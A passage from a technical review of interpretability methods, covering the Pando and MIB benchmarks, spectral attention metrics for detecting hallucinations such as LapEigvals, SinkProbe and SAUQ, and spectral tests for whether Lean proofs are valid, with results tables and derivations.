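| Relevance patching | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Gradient norm | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |
| Asking the model | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Examples alone | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
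| Tree search | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 |

Without explanations, relevance patching beat the baseline by 4.7 points and the gradient norm by 2.9, while the logit lens made no clear difference. The intervals for the gradient norm and the baseline overlap, but they overstate the uncertainty about the difference because about half of the variance behind them comes from tree depth, which makes prediction harder for every method. The gradient norm also beat the baseline by a similar margin in the other two conditions.

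Asking the model worked best when its explanations were faithful but did worse than the baseline when they were misleading. It also scored slightly above the baseline in the no-explanation condition. *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* reports that these models sometimes gave relevant reasons without being trained to. The no-explanation condition therefore reduces the elicitation confounder but doesn't eliminate it.

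Relevance patching beat the baseline by 2.2 points at depth 1, about 6.5 at depths 2 and 3, and 3.6 at depth 4. At depth 1, the examples alone already gave 94.4%. At depth 4, ten examples can't cover all 16 outcomes, and relevance patching reached only 60.8%. With three examples instead of ten, its average lead grew to about 10 points.

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.1's rule included the right fields, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision (the share of included fields that are correct) and recall (the share of correct fields that are included). One model's real rule for cars used drivetrain, colour and horsepower, but GPT-5.1's rule included only the first two. Precision was 1 and recall was 2/3, so F1 was 0.8.

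| Field F1 (%) | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 78.4 ± 2.7 | 75.7 ± 3.1 | 75.6 ± 3.1 |
| Gradient norm | 73.6 ± 3.1 | 71.4 ± 3.4 | 73.7 ± 3.1 |
| Logit lens | 62.1 ± 4.0 | 60.4 ± 3.8 | 65.1 ± 3.8 |
| Asking the model | 65.7 ± 3.8 | 80.5 ± 2.9 | 56.2 ± 4.3 |
| Examples alone | 61.6 ± 3.9 | 60.1 ± 3.9 | 64.2 ± 3.9 |

Without explanations, relevance patching leads the baseline by 16.8 points in F1 and 4.7 in accuracy. At depth 4, the gaps are 22.7 and 3.6 points. The gradient metrics help identify the fields, but GPT-5.1 still has to infer the thresholds from the examples.

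### What the scores reflect

Zhong and colleagues then analysed the scores directly, without a language model to interpret them. They scored the five two-valued fields in 80 car models. For the logit lens, a field's score was the average logit of its name, such as "brand". They calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on the field, its value, and whether the model's rule used that field.

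If a metric always gives price a score of 8 and colour a score of 2, the field's identity explains all the variation, and the scores give no information about the rule. If the metric instead gives 8 to every field in the rule and 2 to every other field, relevance to the rule explains all the variation. A value of 1 in the table would mean all the variation is explained, and the second and third columns show how much more each factor explains beyond those before it.

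| Metric | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 0.034 | +0.019 | +0.555 |
| Gradient norm | 0.053 | +0.020 | +0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | +0.002 | +0.023 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features, by gradient | 0.005 | +0.000 | +0.001 |

The logit lens scores mostly reflect which field is being scored. They barely change when the field matters to the decision, whereas the gradient scores change considerably. Still, the three factors leave about 74% of the variation in the gradient norm unexplained, compared with 39% for relevance patching. Some of that 74% may come from differences in overall gradient size between models or inputs.

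Relevance patching has a practical advantage in the average scores for all ten fields, because every field in the rule averaged higher than any field outside it. The lowest average for a field in the rule was 7.7, and the highest for a field outside it was 7.3. With the gradient norm, price averaged 45.6 when the rule didn't use it, while colour averaged only 25.8 when the rule did. Gemma splits numbers into one token per digit, so a field like price has more token scores to add up.

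Comparing each field only with itself across models removes this problem. With this comparison, the average AUROC for telling whether the rule used a field was 0.90 for relevance patching, 0.85 for the gradient norm and 0.50 for the logit lens. But an auditor with a single model can't make this comparison.

The logit lens could do poorly on this test even when its readings were correct. The models only had to output yes or no, so there was no reason to expect the name of the deciding field among the likely next words. In one model that answered yes to used cars, "yes" was already the lens's top word at layer 12 of 26. That reading was correct, but GPT-5.1 already had the model's answer.

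### A bound on the gain in accuracy

A tool can improve the best possible predictions only if it provides information that the examples and explanations don't. Zhong and colleagues express this as a bound. Let D be the ten answered inputs, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

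The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The lower bound is 0 because a predictor can always ignore the tool.

For the upper bound, let *p* be the probability of a yes given what the predictor knows. The best guess is the more likely answer, so its accuracy is ½ + |*p* − ½|. The tool changes *p*, and the gain in accuracy can't exceed the average size of that change. Pinsker's inequality limits the size of each change to the square root of half the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of answers. The average KL divergence is the conditional mutual information, which gives the bound.

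Suppose the probability of a yes is 0.5 before the predictor sees the tool's output, then moves to 0.6 or 0.4 equally often. Accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. The mutual information is 0.020 nats, so the bound is also about 10 points. If the probability instead starts at 0.9 and moves to 0.8 or 1.0, the mutual information is larger, at 0.075 nats, but accuracy stays at 90% because yes is still the best guess either way.

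The bound applies to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 isn't. Even if the mutual information were zero, a tool could raise GPT-5.1's accuracy by pointing out a pattern already in the ten examples. The tree search used only those examples and reached 77.1% without explanations, almost matching the gradient norm, and it beat the gradient norm in the other two conditions. Although it had the advantage of knowing that the rule was a tree, its results suggest that the examples held more information than GPT-5.1 used. A gain over GPT-5.1 with examples alone therefore isn't enough to show that a tool added information. The AUROCs are better evidence, because they show that the gradient scores separate relevant fields from irrelevant ones.

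### Limits of the comparison

Pando's main methods included only two of the five metrics, gradient saliency and the logit lens. Attention weights and probing classifiers appear only in an automated search, in which Claude Code tested 78 versions of the pipeline over about 25 hours and discarded both techniques. The best version reached 82.7% on the car models, compared with 80.7% for relevance patching, a difference within the margin of error.

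Attention rollout would fit the same test, since a researcher could add up its token scores for each field. Attention entropy wouldn't, because it doesn't show which tokens receive attention. A probe would need a suitable target, because one trained to read a car's colour might succeed whether or not the rule used colour.

All 720 models come from one small base model, and the fine-tuning changed only the query and value matrices in its attention heads. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on models with planted behaviours can vary considerably with the training method, and that it is unclear whether a tool's benefits carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

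The fields are also named or described explicitly in the input, which suits metrics that score tokens. A rule based on something the text only implies, such as whether a customer sounds impatient, would be harder to find with these metrics. *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* therefore advises trusting the negative results more than the positive ones. Even the negative results apply only to the tools as tested, because Zhong and colleagues didn't adapt the logit lens or the sparse autoencoders to the fine-tuned models.

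GPT-5.1 also received the two methods' outputs in different forms. The gradient scores came with a total for each field and a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule, while the logit lens output was a list of the top 50 words at each layer. This difference probably isn't the main reason for the lens's poor result, because accuracy didn't improve when Zhong and colleagues added the logits of the field names. On two scenarios, accuracy was 73.3% with the added logits, 73.7% with the ordinary lens output and 74.0% with examples alone.

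### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods by what happens when a researcher changes a model's internals. It doesn't measure how well a method helps predict answers to new inputs, so the elicitation confounder doesn't arise. The benchmark has two parts.

In the first part, each method selects the connections inside the model that matter most for a task. The benchmark keeps those connections and gives all the others the values they would have on a different input. It then measures how much this changes the model's preference for the right answer, averaged over selections of different sizes. A perfect score is 0, and random selections score about 0.7.

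The best method overall estimates the effect of each connection by averaging gradients along a path between the two inputs, as integrated gradients does. With Qwen-2.5 on the gift sentences, it scored 0.02, compared with 0.15 for a single gradient. With Llama-3.1 on hard science questions, the single gradient did slightly better, scoring 0.18 compared with 0.22 for the averaged gradients.

In the second part, each method has to find where a hidden state stores a particular variable, such as the 1 carried to the tens column in 17 + 25. The researcher replaces that variable with its value from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried, and the model should then answer 32.

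Distributed alignment search, which learns directions in the hidden state from examples of the expected changes, performed best. Its swaps gave the expected result 77% of the time on Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, when the target was the position of the right answer in multiple-choice questions. Selecting individual coordinates of the hidden state gave 66%, and selecting sparse-autoencoder features gave 58%.

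*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used this benchmark. Combining several gradient-based estimates often improved the selection of connections, though no method won on every measure. A nonlinear version of distributed alignment search raised the success rate for swapping a city's country from 58% to 70% on Llama-3.1. Arad and colleagues warn that a method this flexible may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, the same problem that Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed in flexible probes.

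## Eigenvalues of attention maps as hallucination detectors

The tools in Pando and MIB read hidden states, gradients or individual components, whereas spectral metrics treat a whole attention matrix as a graph and compute its eigenvalues. Researchers have used spectral metrics mainly to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or that the source text doesn't support. Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) proposed one such method, LapEigvals, in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*. They suspected that models hallucinate when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens. The eigenvalues of a graph's Laplacian can reveal such bottlenecks.

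### The graph Laplacian

A graph consists of nodes joined by weighted edges. If the edges have no direction, their weights form a symmetric matrix W, and a node's degree is the sum of the weights of its edges. With the degrees on the diagonal of a matrix D, the Laplacian is L = D − W. For any list of numbers *x*, one per node,

$$x^\top L x = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(x_i-x_j)^2$$

This sum is never negative, and it is 0 when every node has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest reflects how well connected the graph is, and a small value indicates a bottleneck. For example, three nodes in a row, joined by two edges of weight 1, give eigenvalues of 0, 1 and 3. Weakening one edge to 0.1 changes them to 0, 0.15 and 2.05, and removing that edge lowers the second eigenvalue to 0.

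In an attention graph, the nodes are tokens, and the weight a_ij is an edge between token *i* and a token *j* that it draws on. These edges have a direction, so there are two possible degrees. The weights a token gives out always sum to 1, which makes that degree useless for telling tokens apart. Binkowski and colleagues instead use the attention a token receives, averaged over itself and all later tokens. In a text of T tokens,

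$$d_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T} a_{ui}, \qquad L = D - A$$

This matrix has the form of a Laplacian but lacks its main properties. Its rows and columns don't generally sum to 0, its eigenvalues can be negative, and a small eigenvalue doesn't indicate a bottleneck. LapEigvals also keeps the largest eigenvalues, whereas the bottleneck in the three-node graph appears in the second-smallest eigenvalue. Good detection results therefore wouldn't confirm the bottleneck hypothesis.

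### What the eigenvalues measure

The eigenvalues of a matrix M are the numbers λ for which the determinant of M − λI is zero. Under a causal mask, every entry of A above the diagonal is zero, and the same is true of D − A. The determinant of such a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so the equation becomes

$$(m_{11}-\lambda)(m_{22}-\lambda)\cdots(m_{TT}-\lambda)=0$$

and the eigenvalues are the diagonal entries themselves. Binkowski and colleagues mention this as a computational advantage, because it avoids an expensive calculation. It also shows what LapEigvals measures. The eigenvalue for token *i* is

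$$\lambda_i = d_i - a_{ii}$$

or the average attention the token receives minus the attention it pays to itself.

AttentionScore, an older detector from the LLM-Check method of Sriramanan and colleagues (2024), simplifies in the same way. It uses the logarithm of the determinant of each attention matrix, which for a causal matrix is the sum of the logged self-attention weights. Averaged over H heads and T tokens, it is

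$$\mathrm{AttentionScore} = \frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln a^{(h)}_{ii}$$

The two example matrices show the difference between these quantities.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention weights (eigenvalues of A) | 1, 0.5, 0.2 | 1, 0.5, 0.2 |
| Average of their logarithms | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Average attention received | 0.70, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.57, 0.55, 0.20 |
| Eigenvalues of D − A | −0.30, −0.15, 0 | −0.43, 0.05, 0 |

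AttentionScore and the eigenvalues of A are the same for both matrices. LapEigvals differs between them because D contains the column averages, and token 1 receives more attention in A1.

These eigenvalues depend on how the graph is connected only through those averages. Suppose tokens 3 and 4 have the attention rows (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0) and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1). Swapping their weights on tokens 1 and 2 makes each attend mainly to a different token, but leaves the column averages, the diagonal and therefore all the eigenvalues unchanged. LapEigvals is defined as a spectral metric, but computing it takes only averaging and subtraction.

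### LapEigvals as a trained detector

For each head, LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues and keeps the *k* largest. With 1,024 heads and *k* = 100, this gives 102,400 numbers per answer. Binkowski and colleagues compressed them to 512 with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and trained a logistic regression to separate hallucinations from correct answers.

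They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5, using six question-answering datasets of 817 to 10,000 questions each. The models generated the answers, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether they were correct. The comparison included AttentionScore, which needs no training, and two trained baselines, AttnLogDet and AttnEigvals. AttnLogDet gives the classifier a separate log-determinant for each head, and AttnEigvals gives it the largest eigenvalues of A. The table shows test AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

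| Dataset | AttentionScore | AttnLogDet | AttnEigvals | LapEigvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.769 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.589 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.538 | 0.748 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.842 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.814 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were TruthfulQA with all three models and NQ-Open with Llama-3.2-3B, where it trailed by 0.001. Its average lead over AttnEigvals was about 0.03. These scores come from a single run without error estimates, so the smaller differences could be noise. For each result, Binkowski and colleagues tried five values of *k* and selected the best, which gives LapEigvals and AttnEigvals a slight advantage over AttnLogDet.

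The LapEigvals paper concludes that the Laplacian is the crucial step. AttnEigvals uses only the weight each token gives itself, so the result can be described more simply: the attention a token receives helps to predict errors. This helps to explain why LapEigvals with *k* = 5 beat AttnEigvals with *k* = 100 on TriviaQA. The first token can attend only to itself, so the largest eigenvalue of A is 1 on every input and one of AttnEigvals's features is constant.

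AttentionScore and AttnLogDet both start from the same self-attention weights, so the large gap between them shows how much the training matters. A classifier that used all layers did better than one restricted to the best single layer. When Binkowski and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, LapEigvals lost about as much accuracy as the baselines did, and all the methods transferred poorly to TruthfulQA.

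### SinkProbe

If received attention provides the useful signal, a classifier might not need the subtraction. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) tested this in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their method, SinkProbe, gives each token a sink score, which is the average attention it receives, and trains a logistic regression on the *k* highest scores from every head. The sink score is the d_i in the LapEigvals formula, so they conclude that LapEigvals already encodes sink scores. This is true of most tokens, but LapEigvals usually discards the main sink. The first token's self-attention weight is 1, so its eigenvalue is d₁ − 1, which can't be above 0. If every later token gives the first token 84% of its attention, that eigenvalue is about −0.16. No other token's eigenvalue can be lower, because each has at most 16% of its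 attention left for itself. LapEigvals keeps only the *k* largest eigenvalues, so it would drop the first token's in any text with more than *k* tokens, whereas SinkProbe would rank that token first.

The comparison covered four models and seven datasets, including two sets of math problems, GSM8K and UMWP. It also included two detectors that distinguish the prompt from the response. LookbackLens measures how much of a head's attention goes to the response. MTopDiv finds the shortest network of attention links that connects all the response tokens to the prompt, and measures its total length. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUROCs for Llama-3.2-3B over five cross-validation folds.

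| Dataset | AttnLogDet | LapEigvals | LookbackLens | MTopDiv | SinkProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.819 ± 0.010 | 0.825 ± 0.009 | 0.835 ± 0.017 | 0.816 ± 0.026 | 0.845 ± 0.017 |
| HaluEval-QA | 0.817 ± 0.012 | 0.837 ± 0.011 | 0.836 ± 0.009 | 0.846 ± 0.009 | 0.847 ± 0.008 |
| NQ-Open | 0.723 ± 0.014 | 0.736 ± 0.012 | 0.743 ± 0.020 | 0.754 ± 0.012 | 0.758 ± 0.016 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.739 ± 0.009 | 0.753 ± 0.014 | 0.765 ± 0.008 | 0.764 ± 0.010 | 0.769 ± 0.010 |
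| TriviaQA | 0.789 ± 0.009 | 0.824 ± 0.017 | 0.811 ± 0.015 | 0.827 ± 0.018 | 0.835 ± 0.017 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.771 ± 0.048 | 0.748 ± 0.047 | 0.741 ± 0.072 | 0.757 ± 0.044 | 0.785 ± 0.059 |
| UMWP | 0.809 ± 0.017 | 0.720 ± 0.010 | 0.749 ± 0.020 | 0.735 ± 0.017 | 0.757 ± 0.017 |

Binkowski and colleagues (2026) report that SinkProbe had the best average in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. It beat LapEigvals in 25 of the 27 combinations with consistent figures, but by only 0.02 on average. Most of these differences are about the size of the standard deviations. They may still be meaningful, because all the methods are tested on the same answers and a hard fold lowers every score. The spread of the differences within folds would show how reliable the lead is. Even without it, a lead in 25 of 27 combinations is unlikely to be pure chance, and it is good evidence that subtracting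 self-attention doesn't help.

Self-attention can still be informative on its own. On UMWP, AttnLogDet beat SinkProbe by 0.05 and LapEigvals by 0.09 with Llama-3.2-3B, although SinkProbe did better with the other three models.

The results also depend on the set-up. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, AttentionScore had an AUROC of 0.515 in the 2025 comparison and 0.672 in this one. Text length may explain the difference, since the 2026 formula divides by the number of tokens. Neither comparison includes length as a baseline. Averaging doesn't remove the influence of length on sink scores, because the highest few scores in a head come from a larger pool when the text is longer. Both comparisons also omit probes on hidden states, which did far better than attention entropy in Aiersilan's tests.

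SinkProbe's signal is concentrated in a small part of the model. When Binkowski and colleagues forced the classifier to use few features, it kept between 1% and 4% of the full set. The highest-ranked sink was almost always in the prompt, but on the mathematics problems the next ones were often in the response. The layers most useful to the classifier tended to be those where hallucinated answers had larger attention outputs. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the sinks that matter carry large value vectors, but warn that it doesn't show sinks cause hallucinations.

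### Singular values and the token difference operator

Singular values are harder to reduce to simple averages. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of AᵀA and measure how much a matrix A stretches vectors in different directions. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) points out that a causal mask fixes a matrix's eigenvalues but not its singular values. The example matrices A1 and A2 have the same eigenvalues, but the singular values are 1.31, 0.44 and 0.17 for A1 and 1.21, 0.68 and 0.12 for A2.

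Attention sinks distort singular values too. Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, consider a head in which all *n* tokens attend only to the first. Its largest singular value is √*n*, which looks like a strong flow of information, yet every position receives the same vector. They correct for this with the token difference operator, which takes into account how much attention each token receives. If c_j is the total attention that token *j* receives, the operator has the same eigenvalues as MᵀM, where

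$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sqrt{c_j}}$$

The largest eigenvalue is now 1 for every head and corresponds to the part of the output that is the same at every position. The other eigenvalues describe how much of the variation between value vectors survives. The surviving share is at most √λ₂, where λ₂ is the second eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are 1, 0.24 and 0.14 for A1, and 1, 0.45 and 0.06 for A2. At most 49% of the variation therefore survives in A1 and 67% in A2, with each token weighted by the attention it receives.

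Viganò and colleagues condense the eigenvalues into the participation ratio, which is high when many of them are similar in size:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\big(\sum_k \lambda_k\big)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

The participation ratio is 0.59 for A1 and 0.63 for A2. On 200 inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, it depended less on the strength of the attention sink than attention entropy, the log-determinant or the same ratio computed from AᵀA did. It also tracked the number of dimensions in a head's output more closely. The match can't be perfect because the output also depends on the value vectors. In one example, a head that copied information from one position to another had a high participation ratio but a low-dimensional output.

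Viganò and colleagues' uncertainty estimator, Spectral Attention Uncertainty Quantification (SAUQ), checks for a drop in the participation ratio in heads that normally pass on a lot of information. It needs one forward pass and no labelled answers. They say it improves on related attention-based methods, mainly on long inputs such as documents to summarise. A comparison with LapEigvals or SinkProbe would have to account for their use of a classifier trained on labelled answers.

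Another test of SAUQ used a task in which the model copies a string of zeros that may contain a single 1. On longer strings, perplexity and next-token entropy barely distinguished inputs with a 1 from those without, while SAUQ still distinguished them. This shows that attention can reflect a detail that is barely detectable in the output probabilities, but the test doesn't measure how well SAUQ predicts which answers are wrong.

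### The orientation-blindness theorem

Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, study what metrics of this kind can't detect. They also start from the matrix M, whose squared singular values are the eigenvalues of the token difference operator. Transposing M swaps its rows and columns, which reverses every edge in the graph. A metric that has the same value for M and its transpose therefore can't detect which way information flows. They call such metrics orientation-blind and prove that these include every metric that depends only on the singular values of M, or only on the eigenvalues of its symmetric part, (M + Mᵀ)/2.

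Transposing leaves the symmetric part unchanged because it only swaps the two terms in the sum. For the singular values, Dahlem and colleagues place M and its transpose in a larger matrix:

$$H(M) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & M \\ M^\top & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of H(M) are the singular values of M, each with a plus and a minus sign. Moving the second half of H(M)'s rows and columns ahead of the first half swaps M and Mᵀ. Reordering a matrix's rows and columns in the same way never changes its eigenvalues, so M and Mᵀ have the same singular values.

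Their smallest example has two tokens. In one matrix the second token draws only on the first, and in the other the first draws only on the second:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both have singular values of 1 and 0.

The theorem is correct, but it matters less for decoder-only models than you would expect from its name. The causal mask fixes the direction of every edge in advance, so there is no reversed pattern for a metric to confuse with the real one. In an encoder such as BERT, where tokens can attend in both directions, a metric that ignores direction loses information that could vary between inputs.

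### Whether the theorem covers LapEigvals

Dahlem and colleagues list LapEigvals among the orientation-blind metrics and describe it as using the Laplacian of a symmetrised graph, in which each pair of tokens shares one undirected weight. They didn't test it, partly because they considered this structural argument sufficient. But the definition in the LapEigvals paper doesn't symmetrise anything. D contains the attention matrix's column averages, so transposing the matrix replaces them with its row averages.

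Transposing the attention matrix changes the eigenvalues that LapEigvals uses, so LapEigvals isn't orientation-blind as Dahlem and colleagues define the term. For the example matrix A1, the eigenvalues are −0.30, −0.15 and 0. The columns of its transpose are the rows of A1, which sum to 1 and have one, two and three nonzero entries, so their averages are 1, 0.5 and 0.33. Subtracting the self-attention weights gives eigenvalues of 0, 0 and 0.13. The transpose of A2 has the same eigenvalues, so transposing removes the column averages that distinguish A1 from A2.

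Transposing the attention matrix A before computing D − A can change the eigenvalues that LapEigvals uses, because D must be recomputed from the transposed matrix. Transposing D − A itself would leave its eigenvalues unchanged, as with any square matrix. Transposing the attention matrix doesn't affect AttentionScore, which uses only the diagonal, or metrics based on the token difference operator's eigenvalues, including the participation ratio that SAUQ uses.

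Dahlem and colleagues make a related mistake when they write that the sum of the entries of D grows with the length of the text. This is true of total received attention but not necessarily of the averages that LapEigvals uses. If every token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see, the totals add up to the number of tokens, while the averages add up to no more than about 1.64. LapEigvals can still depend on length in other ways. In the same example, the first token's eigenvalue is −0.71 in a text of 10 tokens and −0.99 in one of 1,000.

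### Asymmetry and self-attention

Dahlem and colleagues propose the asymmetry coefficient G to complement the singular values. It compares the size of the antisymmetric part, (M − Mᵀ)/2, with the size of M, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They note that G is the same for M and Mᵀ, so it measures how asymmetric the matrix is but not the direction of the asymmetry.

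For a causal matrix, G reduces to a measure of self-attention. Each entry below the diagonal has a zero opposite it, so it contributes half its square to the antisymmetric part, and the diagonal contributes nothing. If *q* is the diagonal's share of the sum of squared entries of M, then

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{2}}$$

G is therefore 0 when every token attends only to itself and rises to about 0.71 when none does.

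Dahlem and colleagues tested whether G improves a classifier that already uses metrics based on singular values. Adding G improved the classifier by a statistically significant amount in 5 of 15 combinations of model and dataset and significantly worsened it in one, with an average AUROC gain of 0.012. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the AUROC on HaluEval from 0.721 to 0.745. They attribute this gain to information about orientation, but G can't provide such information. In a causal model like Llama, self-attention is a more likely source of the gain.

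### Signal beyond received attention

Their experiments also address whether a spectral metric can add anything to the attention each token receives. They measured two quantities. Conductance is low when a group of tokens exchanges little attention with the rest, which makes it a direct measure of a bottleneck. Finding its exact value is computationally infeasible for long texts, so they estimated it. The other quantity is the second-largest singular value of M, σ₂. A classical result called the Cheeger inequality links it to the conductance φ:

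$$\frac{\phi^2}{2} \le 1-\sigma_2 \le 2\phi$$

A value of σ₂ close to 1 therefore implies a bottleneck.

They compared each attention matrix with random ones in which every token received the same amount of attention as in the original, and scored how far the original deviated from them. After this adjustment, conductance separated hallucinated from factual answers with an AUROC of only 0.51–0.57, while σ₂ still reached 0.72–0.80. Most of the signal in conductance came from which tokens received attention, much as in LapEigvals and SinkProbe. The σ₂ result is better evidence that the spectrum contains a signal that column averages miss. But it comes from a few small, older models, including GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, which processed the benchmark's answers rather than generating their own.

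Response length is a serious confounder in this data. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.96 on HaluEval, 0.74 on MedHallu (a set of medical questions) and 0.56 on TruthfulQA. On HaluEval with Pythia-160M, Dahlem and colleagues report Cohen's *d* of −2.6 for conductance and only 0.04 for attention entropy. The conductance *d* corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.97, which matches the conductance result without any control for length. Comparing only answers of similar length, as a later section explains, reduced the best conductance score to 0.82.

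The direction of the effect also changed between datasets. Hallucinated answers had lower conductance than factual ones on HaluEval but slightly higher conductance on MedHallu, so a threshold rule chosen on one dataset would tend to flag factual answers on the other. With length controlled, a classifier using conductance and σ₂ on Llama-3.1-8B reached 0.721 on HaluEval, 0.609 on TruthfulQA and 0.547 on MedHallu.

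## A spectral test for valid mathematical reasoning

In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) reports much larger effects for spectral metrics on mathematical proofs than other researchers have found for hallucinations. Noël passed 454 proofs through seven language models and found that a single spectral number separated valid from invalid proofs with Cohen's *d* of up to 3.30.

The proofs address competition problems from the MiniF2F benchmark and are written in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every step. People wrote the 154 valid proofs, and language models generated the 300 invalid ones. The seven models processed only finished proofs, so the metrics describe how a model responds to a proof, not how it reasons while writing one.

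### Four diagnostics

Noël makes the attention graph undirected by averaging each attention matrix with its transpose, then averages over the H heads in a layer:

$$W = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\tfrac12\big(A^{(h)} + A^{(h)\top}\big), \qquad L = D - W$$

Here D holds the ordinary degrees of W, so L is a true graph Laplacian, unlike the matrix that LapEigvals uses. For the example matrices, the edge weights are:

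| Edge | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tokens 1 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tokens 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Swapping the names of tokens 1 and 2 turns one graph into the other, so both have the same eigenvalues: 0, 0.470 and 0.830.

The **Fiedler value**, the second-smallest eigenvalue, is 0.470 in both cases. Like attention entropy, it can't show whether the last token attends mainly to token 1 or token 2. Noël interprets a high Fiedler value as a sign of efficient communication across the whole text, but very different attention patterns can have the same value. For example, with causal attention over three or more tokens, the Fiedler value is 0.5 both when every token spreads its attention evenly and when every token attends only to the first.

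The other three diagnostics also use the hidden states. Each eigenvector of L is a pattern of values over the tokens, called a mode. A mode with a small eigenvalue varies little between strongly connected tokens, and a mode with a large eigenvalue varies a lot. Any set of hidden states is a mixture of these modes. Let *p_m* be the share of the hidden states' total squared size that belongs to mode *m*, with the N modes in order of increasing eigenvalue. Then

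$$\mathrm{HFER} = \sum_{m>N/2} p_m, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = -\sum_m p_m\ln p_m, \qquad \mathrm{Smoothness} = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \lambda_m p_m}{\lambda_N}$$

The **high-frequency energy ratio** (HFER) is the share of energy in the upper half of the modes. **Spectral entropy** (SE) measures how evenly the hidden states spread over the modes. It differs from the entropy of an attention row. **Smoothness** is high when strongly connected tokens have similar hidden states.

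Suppose the three tokens have the one-dimensional hidden states 1, 0 and 0.

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler value | 0.470 | 0.470 |
| Shares of the three modes | 0.333, 0.010, 0.657 | 0.333, 0.564, 0.102 |
| HFER | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Spectral entropy | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Smoothness | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Spectral entropy and smoothness distinguish the two matrices here because the hidden states identify the individual tokens. HFER does not distinguish them, because with only three tokens the upper half of the spectrum includes every mode except the constant one.

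Three of the four diagnostics use hidden states, so good results don't show that the information comes from attention. Noël doesn't test whether the same hidden states would separate the proofs equally well if an unrelated graph replaced the attention graph.

### Three estimates of accuracy

Noël classifies a proof by comparing one diagnostic at one layer with a threshold. Tuning the threshold on the full dataset gave accuracies of 85.9% to 95.6%. Choosing the diagnostic, layer and threshold with nested cross-validation gave 82.8% to 85.9%. A single split into training, validation and test sets gave 73.6% to 83.5%.

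| Model | Diagnostic with the reported *d* | Size of *d* | Nested accuracy (%) | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Fiedler value, layer 0 | 3.02 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HFER, layer 11 | 2.97 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HFER, layer 30 | 3.00 | 85.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Spectral entropy, layer 0 | 2.93 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HFER, layer 26 | 2.43 | 85.0 | 80.2 |
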